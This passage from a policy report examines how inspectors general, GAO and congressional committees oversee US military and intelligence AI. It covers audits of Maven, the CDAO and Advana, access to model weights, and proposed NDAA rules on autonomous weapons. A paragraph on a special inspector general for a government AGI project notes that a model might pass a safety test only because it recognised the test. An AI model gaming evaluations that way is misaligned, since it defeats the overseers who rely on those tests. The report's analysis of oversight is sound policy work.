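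The inspector general's right to the weights is less clear if the company keeps them sealed and gives the Pentagon only the model's answers. The weights may then not be "available to" the department, in which case the inspector general would have to subpoena the company. Inspectors general can subpoena "data in any medium", which seems broad enough for both weights and a contractor's logs. The company could still argue in court that the auditors do not need its most valuable trade secret. The intelligence inspectors general have an easier case, because their statutes omit the words "available to" and give them direct access to materials that relate to their agencies' programmes.

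These rights are useful only if the evidence exists. If the software does not record which summary the officer saw, the inspector general cannot obtain that record later. Some officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment.

Auditors can learn a lot without running the model. Using ordinary audit methods, they could compare a sample of logged summaries with the original intercepts, count the errors and find out who approved the last update. They could discover, for example, that the summary of the warehouse evidence didn't mention that the intercept was three months old. They would need to run the model themselves to find out why it leaves out dates, or whether it would do so in another language. That requires secure computers powerful enough for the model, test questions with known answers, and staff who can interpret the results.

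The law does not ensure that an inspector general has such staff. Inspectors general are to be chosen for demonstrated ability in fields such as accounting, auditing, law and investigations, and the two intelligence posts also require relevant security experience. None of the lists includes computing. The Intelligence Community's inspector general must ensure that employees have suitable clearances and training. At the Pentagon, an evaluations branch for space, intelligence, engineering and oversight is responsible for the AI follow-up, so the work is not left entirely to financial auditors.

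Inspectors general can also hire outside experts, but the law caps the experts' daily pay. For the Intelligence Community's inspector general, the limit is the daily equivalent of the top rate on the main federal pay scale, which is far below what leading AI engineers earn. The office can avoid that cap by contracting with companies and research groups for studies and analysis, if Congress provides the money and the experts can get clearances. If the president's budget would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, the president must send the inspector general's comments to Congress with it.

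Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, thinks inspectors general and GAO are unlikely to have the deep technical expertise to test how a frontier AI project manages its risks. Few people know both AI and auditing, partly because assessing AI risks is such a new field. This is a judgement about the profession rather than a count of any office's staff, but it is plausible given how few AI specialists the Pentagon's own Responsible AI Division has managed to hire.

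### A special inspector general for a government AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal concerns a hypothetical project in which the US government directly controls the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas. If the project took the form of a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could audit it. Inspectors general can already investigate a "substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety", which might cover a catastrophic AI risk. But an employee may struggle to show that a danger is specific, because experts disagree about what the dangers are and when they might arrive.

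The paper therefore suggests a special inspector general with technical staff, like those created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescue after the 2008 financial crisis. The staff might come from organisations that test AI models, such as METR, or from risk management in other high-stakes industries. They would check whether the project followed its safety rules and also look for ways the rules could fail. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to a team at Anthropic that tries to demonstrate weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. A model might behave well in a safety test only because it has recognised the test, and an auditor who merely confirmed that the test took place would miss this.

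A special inspector general would probably understand the project much better than a general office that also audits fuel contracts and housing. But the proposal would not give the inspector general power to stop anything. Hastings-Woodhouse gives that power to a separate board, which Congress would authorise to approve or forbid training large new models.

The design of the statute would matter as much as the staff. If Congress copied section 408, the defence secretary could halt an audit of the secretary's own project. Congress could instead allow only a short postponement and require immediate notice to the committees. It would also have to decide how long the office should last. The law for the special inspector general for Iraq reconstruction closed that office 180 days after the unspent money fell below $250 million. An office overseeing an AI project would need a different end point,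 because the models may remain in use long after the government has spent the money to build them.

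## What have inspectors general found in military and intelligence AI?

Since 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general has published at least five reports that bear on military AI. They describe weak passwords, late policies, unchecked data and a shrinking programme for reducing civilian harm. None of the reports includes the inspectors' own test of how well a model performs a task.

The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General calls itself DoD OIG or, since September 2025, DoW OIG. When it publishes a report, it labels each recommendation "unresolved" if officials have not agreed to an adequate fix, "resolved" if they have agreed to one but not finished it, or "closed" if the office has checked the completed work. The problem behind a "resolved" recommendation may therefore still exist.

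### Stray keys and uncounted projects

In April 2019 the DoD OIG began an audit of how the Pentagon governed and protected its AI. The auditors learned that the department had no common rules for AI projects, so they narrowed the audit. *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) examines how much progress the department had made in writing such rules, and whether its components and contractors protected AI data from hackers and insiders.

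The auditors first had to find out how many AI projects existed. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office gave them a list of 456, but some had already ended. They then asked the components directly and counted 446. They chose six for site visits, four run by the military services and two by contractors. The sample was not statistical, so it cannot show how common the problems were.

Counting was difficult because each component defined AI differently. At an Air Force laboratory, a technical manager listed a missile project as AI because it used autonomous technology and algorithms, but the project's own manager disagreed because the missiles flew in predefined formations. The research organisation RAND had advised against a single definition, arguing that the technology changes too fast, but the auditors wanted one so that the department could track its projects. The auditors have the better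 argument for oversight, since nobody can apply AI rules to a project that its manager does not count as AI. The Pentagon's later count of 378 uses, in February 2026, is lower than the 2019 figure even though the department had adopted far more AI by then, almost certainly because of how officials counted.

Most of the security faults were ordinary. Two of the four military components did not enforce strong passwords, and two did not review their networks for unusual activity. One contractor's virus scans skipped subfolders. At a Marine Corps site, the auditors found a master key on a desk that could open the server room without the card reader. The chief analyst said he had forgotten to lock the key away.

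The office made 34 recommendations, counting each official's part of a shared recommendation separately. Officials had agreed to or completed 26 by publication. Five of the eight unresolved recommendations concerned the Navy, which disputed a finding but did not respond to the recommendations. A later DoD OIG listing appears to show two still open, one on monitoring networks for unusual activity and the other on securing server racks and keys.

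The director of the Army's AI task force, not an auditor, raised the problem of how the models themselves behave. He commented that nobody can predict an AI system's behaviour in every scenario, which gives attackers gaps to exploit. He wanted the Pentagon to consult bodies such as NIST about weaknesses that ordinary software does not have. The inspector general's office replied that a security classification guide, which tells staff what information to keep secret, should address his concerns. Such a guide might stop an enemy from learning that a recognition program mistakes buses for launchers, but it would not help the Army discover the mistake.

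### Maven's contracts and the CDAO's late policies

The office's next public report on AI examined Project Maven, the programme that grew into the Maven Smart System. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) followed up a classified evaluation from 2019. The 2022 report assessed whether the Maven team and two Army organisations had followed procurement rules when monitoring four contracts and a research agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. Pandemic travel limits prevented site visits, so the evaluators relied on interviews, teleconferences and documents.

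The inspector general's office concluded that the monitoring was good. Officials met the contractors every week, and the Maven team regularly inspected the algorithms' performance in each round of testing and fielding. But the team had not formally documented its methods, so they might have been lost when staff left or the project moved to another agency. The team supplied written procedures before the report came out, and the inspector general's office closed its recommendation on documentation. It also recommended that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider using Maven's methods elsewhere, and officials agreed.

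This result is favourable for Maven and shows that an inspector general can get a fault fixed quickly when the programme agrees. It is much weaker evidence about how well the software works. The evaluators established that other people had inspected the algorithms, but they used no computer-processed data themselves, and the public text gives no error rates. They could have reached the same conclusion even if the software had marked one ordinary warehouse in ten as a rocket store, as long as the contract allowed that rate.

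Two years later the office came closer to examining AI products. Its self-initiated evaluation of the CDAO, part of a series on AI, at first covered procurement and adoption as well as strategy and policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* (2024). The evaluators then dropped the part about acquiring and developing AI products. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) explains that the basic strategy and policy documents needed attention first, and that the evaluators would consider evaluating the products separately.

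From interviews and drafts, they found that these documents were badly late:

- The CDAO's charter, due by 1 June 2022, was still a draft in June 2024.
- The plan for carrying out the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy was also still a draft.
- More than 60 official documents still gave responsibilities to the four organisations that had merged into the CDAO. The draft policies replaced or cancelled only six of them.

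Because of the delay, the CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" included, and therefore about where their duties overlapped. If a server running a language model needed an upgrade, each office could reasonably have expected the other to pay for it.

Federal News Network reported that the CDAO finished the plan before the report came out and that the Pentagon later published the charter. The CDAO also promised an instruction defining key AI terms, because the 2020 audit had already found such definitions lacking. In June 2026, the inspector general's office still counted the evaluation among its reports with open recommendations.

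Inspector General Robert Storch called the evaluation an "important first step" in a DoD OIG press release and said he expected more work on AI to follow. President Trump dismissed him two months later.

### The data that AI tools use

The office's May 2026 audit examined Advana, a repository that collects data from 437 Pentagon computer systems on subjects such as logistics, military readiness and finance. According to CDAO officials, Advana also gives decision makers AI tools for analysing that data. Defense One (2025) reported that Advana had more than 72,000 users by 2023, and that the inspector general had criticised parts of the military the year before for adopting it too slowly.

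DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined whether the CDAO made sure that data arrived in Advana accurate and complete. The auditors excluded the 50 financial systems, which private accounting firms already audit, and tested 20 security controls from a NIST standard. Some controls applied to all of Advana, and they checked others on three of the remaining 387 systems.

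| What the auditors checked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Agreements setting out who is responsible for each data connection | Missing for 78 of 387 systems |
| Access forms for 29 users with special powers over the connections | 26 did not support the access |
| Contractors' access dates on those forms | 14 had passed, one as far back as May 2019 |
| Checks on the accuracy and completeness of incoming data | None across Advana, though users of the three sampled systems had made their own |
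| Warnings to a system's owner when a transfer failed | Not automatic; owners had to sign up for them |

The missing data checks matter most for AI. If a supply system reports 12,000 missiles in a depot that holds 1,200, a simple rule about acceptable values could block the entry. Without that rule, a program that plans resupply may send the next shipment elsewhere, and anyone who reads only its answer might see no flaw in its reasoning.

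Such mistakes could soon affect more AI systems. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the CDAO to turn Advana's central data layer into a "War Data Platform" for AI agents and other applications across the department, according to the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026). The auditors had collected the access forms in April 2025, and the Pentagon was already rebuilding the system when their findings appeared. The Department of War has announced that an independent examination found the new platform's controls over financial reporting effective, but the inspector general's audit covered the other data.

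CDAO officials told the auditors that they had not thought the controls were required for such a large and complicated system, and also blamed staff shortages and turnover. The Pentagon accepted only two of the 12 recommendations in a way that satisfied the auditors. It rejected the call for 78 new agreements and said it would reduce the number of systems that need one. It also argued that it had too many people who could manage data connections, more than 10,000, to review them all. The auditors replied that they had asked only about the small group with special powers.

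The audit does not show that bad data misled anyone. Staff for senior leaders gave few examples of leaders who routinely used Advana's non-financial data. The contractors with expired forms may still have needed their access. The auditors also said they had not checked the accuracy of the source systems' data or of anything Advana produced, so their findings concern the connections rather than the quality of any AI tool's answers.

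### Civilian harm after a strike

Six days after the Advana audit, the office published an evaluation of the Pentagon's plan for preventing and responding to civilian harm. The evaluation affects whether anyone can learn how AI-recommended strikes turn out, though AI was not its subject.

The August 2022 plan has 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. DoW OIG (2026) examined how well the department had carried it out. By February 2025, components had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. They had hired specialists, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and nearly finished a shared data platform. They had not fully met any objective by the deadline.

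Some of the delay began under the Biden administration. Fifteen components had trouble hiring qualified people, and the plan's steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. The reversal came after February 2025, when the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary proposed major changes. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but components had already ended the data platform's funding and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. An official at one military command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.

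The evaluators concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with the civilian harm policy that federal law requires it to have. They recommended a plan for complying with the law and sample materials for components that had fallen behind. Both recommendations were unresolved at publication. The under secretary for policy, who also takes part in both senior reviews of autonomous weapons, agreed that reviews of the policy were under way but saw no need for a compliance plan.

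A former head of harm assessments at the Center of Excellence told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage to the centre and its work. That person had a stake in the programme but also knew it well. The Intercept noted that on the day the report came out, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned data platform could have helped corroborate such reports.

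Without records of this kind, nobody can work out how often targeting software is wrong in actual use. If the software listed a warehouse as a target and the warehouse turned out to have held food, an investigation after the strike would give testers one confirmed error. A few hundred such investigations might show that the software confuses food stores with rocket stores in a particular region. If the military does not investigate, its records may still list the strike as a success.

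### Classified reports and the 2026 follow-up

The public reports reveal little about AI in the intelligence agencies. Besides the 2019 evaluation of Maven, the Pentagon's inspector general has issued at least two classified reports. One, from August 2023, covers the Pentagon intelligence agencies' use of human language technology, or software for handling speech and text. The other, a joint report from February 2026, covers Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images. The titles do not show whether the inspectors tested any models.

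The Pentagon's and the NSA's inspectors general have also announced a joint evaluation of AI in signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. According to Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML*, the evaluation would assess whether the NSA was adding AI to this work in line with Pentagon and Intelligence Community guidance. Such an evaluation could find that the NSA had followed the guidance without measuring how often a model mistranslates phone calls.

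In June 2026, DoW OIG (2026) announced an "Evaluation of a Classified Program" and classified even its objective, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns AI. Published reports also have redactions, which cover the names of the AI projects that auditors visited for the 2020 audit and parts of the Maven contract report's account of how the team inspected the contractors' work.

On 29 June 2026, the Department of War Office of Inspector General opened a follow-up on older AI recommendations. It covers the two classified reports from 2023 and 2026, the CDAO evaluation, and two advisories on quantum technologies from September 2025 and January 2026. The CDAO evaluation is the only public report on AI in the group. The follow-up does not cover the 2020 security audit or the two reports from May 2026. Those two reports have 12 unresolved recommendations between them. The office may revise the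 follow-up's scope and can pursue those recommendations separately.

The office also seems to be meeting more resistance. Eight of the 38 recommendations in the three public reports from 2020 to 2024 were unresolved at publication, compared with 12 of the 14 in the two reports of May 2026. The numbers are small, and some of the 2026 recommendations involved expensive or politically unwelcome changes, so the difference does not prove that officials now take the inspector general less seriously.

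### Do management failures point to technical ones?

Sorted by subject, the public findings concern how the Pentagon manages AI and the work around it.

| Kind of finding | What inspectors found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late plans | CDAO charter two years late; no civilian-harm objective fully met on time | CDAO charter published; civilian-harm recommendations unresolved |
| Contract management | Close monitoring of Maven's contractors, but no formal written procedures | Maven team wrote them |
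| Data security and quality | Weak passwords and unmonitored networks in 2020; faulty access forms and unchecked data in 2026 | Officials accepted most of the 2020 recommendations but few of the 2026 ones |
| Legal compliance | Possible breach of a civilian-harm policy that the law requires | Under secretary saw no need for a compliance plan |
| How a model behaved in use | No public finding | None |

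Management failures may be early signs of technical ones. An office that does not check incoming data is unlikely to notice when bad data distorts a model's answers, and one that cannot say who is responsible for a system will probably be slow to repair it. Understaffing can also cause both kinds of failure. CDAO officials blamed staff shortages for some of Advana's problems, and their office has very few people working on responsible AI.

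The reports are therefore useful as warnings, but no public report traces a model's error back to a management fault. The Maven evaluation also shows that incomplete paperwork does not always mean poor monitoring, since the team watched its algorithms closely. Faulty software with complete paperwork is more dangerous, because auditors who checked only the forms would find nothing wrong.

Another possible reason auditors examine paperwork is that they lack the means to test models. The only technical assistance listed for the 2020 audit team was help choosing which sites to visit. The evaluators of the CDAO dropped AI products from their work, though they gave a different reason. Secrecy alone does not explain the focus on paperwork, because inspectors general at civilian agencies also concentrate on governance. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general listed 20 areas for improvement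 in AI governance, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The inspector general for Veterans Affairs found that clinical staff had received AI chat tools without safeguards, which limited the department's ability to track the tools' errors (Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Report Highlights Governance Issues With AI Chat Tools*).

But the Pentagon's auditors do test technology when they have a precise rule to test it against. In 2020 they checked a contractor's workstations in person and confirmed that the screens locked after 15 minutes, the limit in Pentagon guidance. The NIST standard in the Advana audit dates from 2013, long before language models came into general use, and covers areas such as access and data formats. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor NSPM-11 sets a maximum error rate for models.

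The lack of model tests is therefore probably due at least as much to missing standards as to missing skills, and the Pentagon could supply a standard faster than it could supply a team of AI specialists. It could, for example, require that targeting software mislabel no more than two in every 100 ordinary warehouses as rocket stores, and that each programme keep its test images and results. Auditors could then check the records themselves and pay an outside laboratory to repeat a sample of the tests.

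## What can congressional committees learn and change?

Congress can order changes that an inspector general can only recommend. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence policy bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has a section on carrying out the Pentagon inspector general's recommendations about the welfare of military working dogs, but none of its section titles mentions the inspector general's recommendations on AI.

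### Three sets of committees and their tools

The armed services committees of the House and Senate write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises most Pentagon spending. The intelligence committees write a similar law, the Intelligence Authorization Act, for agencies such as the CIA and the NSA. The appropriations committees provide the money separately, in a single bill that funds both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The 2027 bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

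The intelligence committees can ask how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses Maven to analyse satellite images, the armed services committees can ask how officers use the results in strikes, and the appropriations committees can ask what the system costs. This gives Congress several chances to notice a fault, but each committee may assume that another has asked about Maven's error rate.

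A condition on spending is probably the strongest tool congressional committees have. Under section 1235 of the Senate bill, for example, the Pentagon could not use money authorised by the bill to cut American forces in South Korea below 28,500 until 60 days after the defence secretary had certified that the cut was in the national interest and sent Congress a detailed assessment. Congress could set a similar condition for AI, forbidding the Pentagon to field a program that ranks targets until 60 days after the committees receive its test results.

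Committees also withhold small sums to get an official's attention. Two sections of the Senate bill limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the CDAO. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate bill contains many travel restrictions that last until officials meet set objectives.

Committees can call officials to hearings and subpoena documents and witnesses. They can send staff to read an agency's files, as the Senate intelligence committee did for its study of CIA detention. But if an official defies a subpoena, the committee must usually sue or ask the Justice Department to prosecute, which can take years. The minority party generally cannot issue a subpoena alone. A letter from a single senator, such as the one Ruben Gallego sent about Directive 3000.09, does not oblige anyone to answer.

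One senator can, however, delay a nominee by refusing to let the Senate use its quick confirmation procedure. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions over the Pentagon's policy on travel for abortions. He released most of them after about ten months, though the policy had not changed. A hold on one official who matters to a programme might work better, but only if the Pentagon wanted that person more than it wanted to keep its policy.

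### From all members to the "Gang of Eight"

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but that does not entitle them to all classified information. The more sensitive a programme is, the fewer members are told about it.

| Type of programme | Who in Congress hears about it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classified Pentagon programme | Members and cleared staff of the armed services and appropriations committees |
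| Special access programme, with extra limits on who may know | The same committees, through yearly reports and 30 days' notice before a new programme starts |
| "Waived" special access programme | The chair and senior minority member of each of those committees |
| Intelligence activity | The two intelligence committees |
| Covert action, if the president restricts notice | The Gang of Eight |

10 U.S.C. 119 governs special access programmes, and 50 U.S.C. 3093 governs covert action, meaning secret activity abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge. The Gang of Eight consists of the two party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president may limit notice to these eight only for covert action, and only if extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests make this essential. The other members of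 the intelligence committees must then receive a general description. Within 180 days, the president must either give them full access or explain why the limit has to continue.

Suppose the Pentagon puts the software that ranked a warehouse as a target into a waived special access programme. The programme manager briefs the chair of the House Armed Services Committee and says the software is right 95 per cent of the time. The committee staff member who knows most about AI may not be allowed in the room. The chair may not think to ask whether the test images came from the region where the software is being used, and cannot discuss any worries about the programme with most colleagues. If the CIA used the same software for covert strikes, the president might be able to limit the briefing to the Gang of Eight, four of whom are party leaders with little time for oversight.

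Congress has had trouble overseeing secret technology before. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, learned of a secret NSA surveillance programme that the White House had disclosed to only a few members of Congress. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not fully evaluate the programme without help from staff.

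The budget is also partly secret. The 2027 intelligence bill puts its spending figures in a classified schedule, which the Senate version makes available to the appropriations committees and the president. Every member votes on the public part, which need not show that a particular AI programme exists.

Congress has good reason to accept limits on access, since a leak about how software identifies launchers could help an enemy disguise them. But the limits on staff weaken oversight of AI more than oversight of, say, a secret payment to a foreign politician, because a senator can judge the payment from a short briefing, while judging the software requires someone who can read its test results.

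### What GAO can demand

The Government Accountability Office can assign specialists to spend months on a question that a committee has only an hour to discuss. It begins most of its reviews, including its survey of responsible AI at the Pentagon, because a law requires them or a committee requests them.

Section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code gives GAO a right to agency records. If an agency does not hand over a record within a reasonable time, the head of GAO can send a written request, which the agency head has 20 days to answer. If GAO still cannot inspect the record, it can report the refusal to Congress and the president and then sue. It can also subpoena some records from contractors.

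However, GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the OMB director can also block a suit over certain internal records by certifying that their release would substantially impair the government's work. GAO has had almost no access to the CIA since the early 1960s. Under a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, intelligence agencies are to presume that they will cooperate with GAO, but are generally to withhold information for reviews of intelligence collection, analysis, counterintelligence operations and funding.

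GAO can study how the Army tests a drone much more easily than how the NSA tests a model that translates intercepted phone calls, because the NSA could describe its work as intelligence analysis. GAO does have some access to intelligence agencies, and its survey of responsible AI included two in the Pentagon. For the most secret uses, though, Congress depends mainly on the intelligence committees' staff and on the inspectors general.

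### Who explains the technology to Congress?

Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study new technologies for its committees. In 1988 the office warned of a significant probability that the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The Pentagon was promoting the shield, so Congress was unlikely to hear such a blunt warning from it.

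Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save about $22 million a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has filled part of the gap by setting up a larger science and technology team in 2019 and publishing a framework for auditing AI in 2021. But GAO mostly checks how agencies carry out their programmes, while the old office could assess at the start whether a technology was likely to work.

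Committee staff cover ships, pay, housing and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Much of what they know about a classified model comes from the agency that uses it or the company that sells it. For most drones, the manager responsible for delivering them also leads the Pentagon's dealings with Congress about them. A committee can invite outside experts, but those without clearance can only explain how recognition software fails in general, not whether a particular classified model has the same faults.

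### Three duties to report on autonomous weapons

Since 2023 Congress has required the Pentagon to report on three matters under Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service listed them in March 2026. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes what a waiver notice must contain.

| Law | What the defence committees must receive |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 NDAA, section 251 | Notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, with a description and the reasons |
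| Fiscal 2025 NDAA, section 1066 | A yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1061 | Notice of any waiver, including the weapons covered, the reasons and the expected duration |

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has delivered any of these reports or notices. None appears to be public, and the Congressional Research Service describes the duties without saying whether the Pentagon has met them. The committees may have received classified reports. If the Pentagon has never waived the review, it owes no notice under section 1061.

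If Hegseth signed a new version of the directive on 3 September 2026, the deadline in NSPM-11, the committees should have received notice of it by 3 October. Some members may therefore know whether a new directive exists when the public does not. But the notice can come after the change takes effect, in which case the committees would have to undo a policy instead of commenting on a draft.

The duties also leave out much of what an overseer would want to know. The yearly report covers approvals and deployments but not refusals, which would be the clearest evidence that the senior review stops bad designs. The three duties would probably not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, or any munition wrongly classified as semi-autonomous.

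### What Congress put into law for 2026

The fiscal 2026 NDAA, which includes that year's Intelligence Authorization Act, also requires intelligence agencies to track and evaluate their AI's performance, including its safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness (Section 6602). Section 6603 calls for testing standards and benchmarks for models widely available to the public. The law bans the Chinese model DeepSeek from intelligence agencies and sets up a committee of senior officials to develop policy on artificial general intelligence. The legal think tank LawAI also highlights the law's framework for assessing models, digital "sandboxes" for trying out AI, and security requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys.

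Toh called the rules for intelligence agencies "threadbare" compared with President Biden's NSM-25 framework. An agency could satisfy section 6602 with a yearly form that rates each model's trustworthiness as "high". The section also orders the drafting of template contract terms that would give the government better rights to technical data, but agencies do not have to use them.

These sections became more important when NSM-25 ended six months later, because they still require the intelligence agencies to evaluate their AI, however loosely. An inspector general can at least ask to see the evaluations.

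Section 1654 goes further, but only for missile defence. It reserves decisions to engage targets to federal employees and the armed forces, and it stops the Pentagon from buying interceptions as a subscription service. Congress seems to have been worried about companies rather than software, though a lawyer could argue that the section also excludes software, since a program is not a federal employee. The rule does not cover Maven, which Palantir owns and licenses to the Army.

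The same law will make oversight harder by leaving auditors with less information about what the Pentagon pays for AI and why. Companies must certify the accuracy of their cost data for some defence contracts, and Congress raised the usual threshold for this requirement from $2 million to $10 million. It also exempted "nontraditional" contractors, a category that includes many technology firms.

### The Senate committee's rules for 2027

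On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill with much more detailed rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records a vote of 18 to 9 in closed session. Arms Control Today reports that the AI text largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. The AI text also borrows from a bill by another Democrat, Mark Kelly.

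The committee text keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists features that would make such judgment possible. The warehouse strike example shows what each feature might involve if the Pentagon applied them to the targeting software as well as the missile.

| Requirement | Possible effect in the warehouse strike |
|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the system | An officer can follow the ranking as it changes |
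| People can intervene or shut it down | The officer can remove the warehouse from the list or stop the program |
| Fail-safes allow manual control | Staff can continue choosing targets if the program fails |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | The screen warns that the program is less reliable in snow |
| The system keeps records of targeting data and logic | An investigator can find that the radio intercept was three months old |

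The last requirement would help inspectors general most, because they can obtain only records that somebody kept. Recording the "logic" is harder than recording the data. The program can log its inputs, its version number and the score it gave the warehouse. But a neural network has no written list of reasons, and an explanation that a language model writes afterwards may not match what produced the score.

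A second standard comes from Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), the measure responded to concern that the United States could be legally and ethically exposed. The bill covers any AI capability the Pentagon operates as well as weapons, so it could apply to software that recommends targets. But it defines force as kinetic, which excludes a program that disables an enemy's computers.

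The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), the Coons–Reed bill, shows how the rules might work in detail, though the committee did not copy it exactly. It defines two "levels of human judgment" for weapons. Level 1 covers weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to life, and level 2 covers those whose failure would pose a moderate to high risk. The levels classify risk but do not specify what a person must know or do before a level 2 weapon attacks, so the meaning of "appropriate" would remain open.

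The reviews in the Coons–Reed bill apply to AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so they seem to cover programs such as Maven. But the bill's exceptions, mostly copied from the directive, include autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and the Pentagon could argue that this excludes Maven. If Congress wants to cover software that recommends targets, it needs to name that kind of software explicitly.

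The Coons–Reed bill's exceptions also go further than the directive's. Today, a gun that defends a ship against missiles under an operator's supervision is exempt from the senior review but must still be tested. The bill would exempt it from its testing rules too, because those apply only to systems covered by the bill's general policy. The directive's testing rules would presumably still apply, but only as long as the Pentagon kept them.

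The Coons–Reed bill would put the review into law, making it harder to abolish. But it would also reduce the number of officials who must approve a weapon from three to one, the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary, who also set up the board that removes barriers to AI, would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before the weapon is fielded.

An approval would last three years and cover "substantially similar" variants. Those terms suit a missile, but Hegseth wants to deploy language models within 30 days of their release, so a programme office would have a strong reason to call each new model a similar variant of the last.

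The Coons–Reed bill would require the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, to ensure that every covered system works in realistic conditions, however the Pentagon bought it. This would extend the office's oversight to cheap munitions and fast-track programmes that it does not now oversee. Like the directive, the bill calls for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". But if it covered all 378 of the Pentagon's known uses of AI, each of the office's 45 staff would have about eight to check on top of their present work.

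**A committee's objection.** The Coons–Reed bill also requires staff to monitor deployed AI-enabled weapons consistently. The Army's loitering munition could not meet that rule when an enemy jams its radio link. The Army would need an exception, which works as follows:

1. The munition goes through the normal reviews.
2. The defence secretary determines that it is safer and more reliable for its task than approved weapons with continuous human supervision.
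3. The secretary notifies the armed services and appropriations committees of the intended use.
4. The exception applies if none of these committees objects within 30 days.

This would give Congress a say before a weapon is in use, which no existing reporting duty does. It may not be enforceable, though. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot veto executive decisions without passing a law, and an objection by one committee looks very much like such a veto. Agencies often respect committees' objections anyway, because the same committees write their budgets.

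**Prohibitions.** The committee text would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. It would put into law part of what the Biden framework had prohibited as policy. It would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. Under the committee text, a program could therefore recommend which missile silos to strike as long as a person decided whether to launch.

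The committee's bill would also ban both lethal force without appropriate human judgement and the use of AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Coons–Reed version exempts monitoring done with a warrant and activities that follow "applicable provisions of law". Since agencies usually argue that their surveillance is lawful, the second exemption could leave the ban with little effect. Arms Control Today found the committee text less specific on domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

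A central repository of AI incidents would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If one unit's software marked a bus as a launcher and an officer noticed in time, testers elsewhere could learn of the error before it led someone to fire. The repository would be the closest thing yet to a record of how military AI behaves in use. It would work only if operators could report mistakes without harming their careers, and it would help outside overseers only if they could read the entries.

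The committee's bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and another section would help it deploy AI agents "at scale and speed", Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reported. The bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to a committee staff member, that command would have some authority over testing, so the people who use the drones would also help decide how to test them.

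The Senate intelligence committee's own 2027 bill is more modest. Its sections cover clear labelling of AI outputs used for targeting, reporting of novel uses of AI, and a review by the Director of National Intelligence of how agencies use AI to support targeting. With a label, the officer in the warehouse example would at least know that a language model wrote the half-page summary.

### The House version and the final bill

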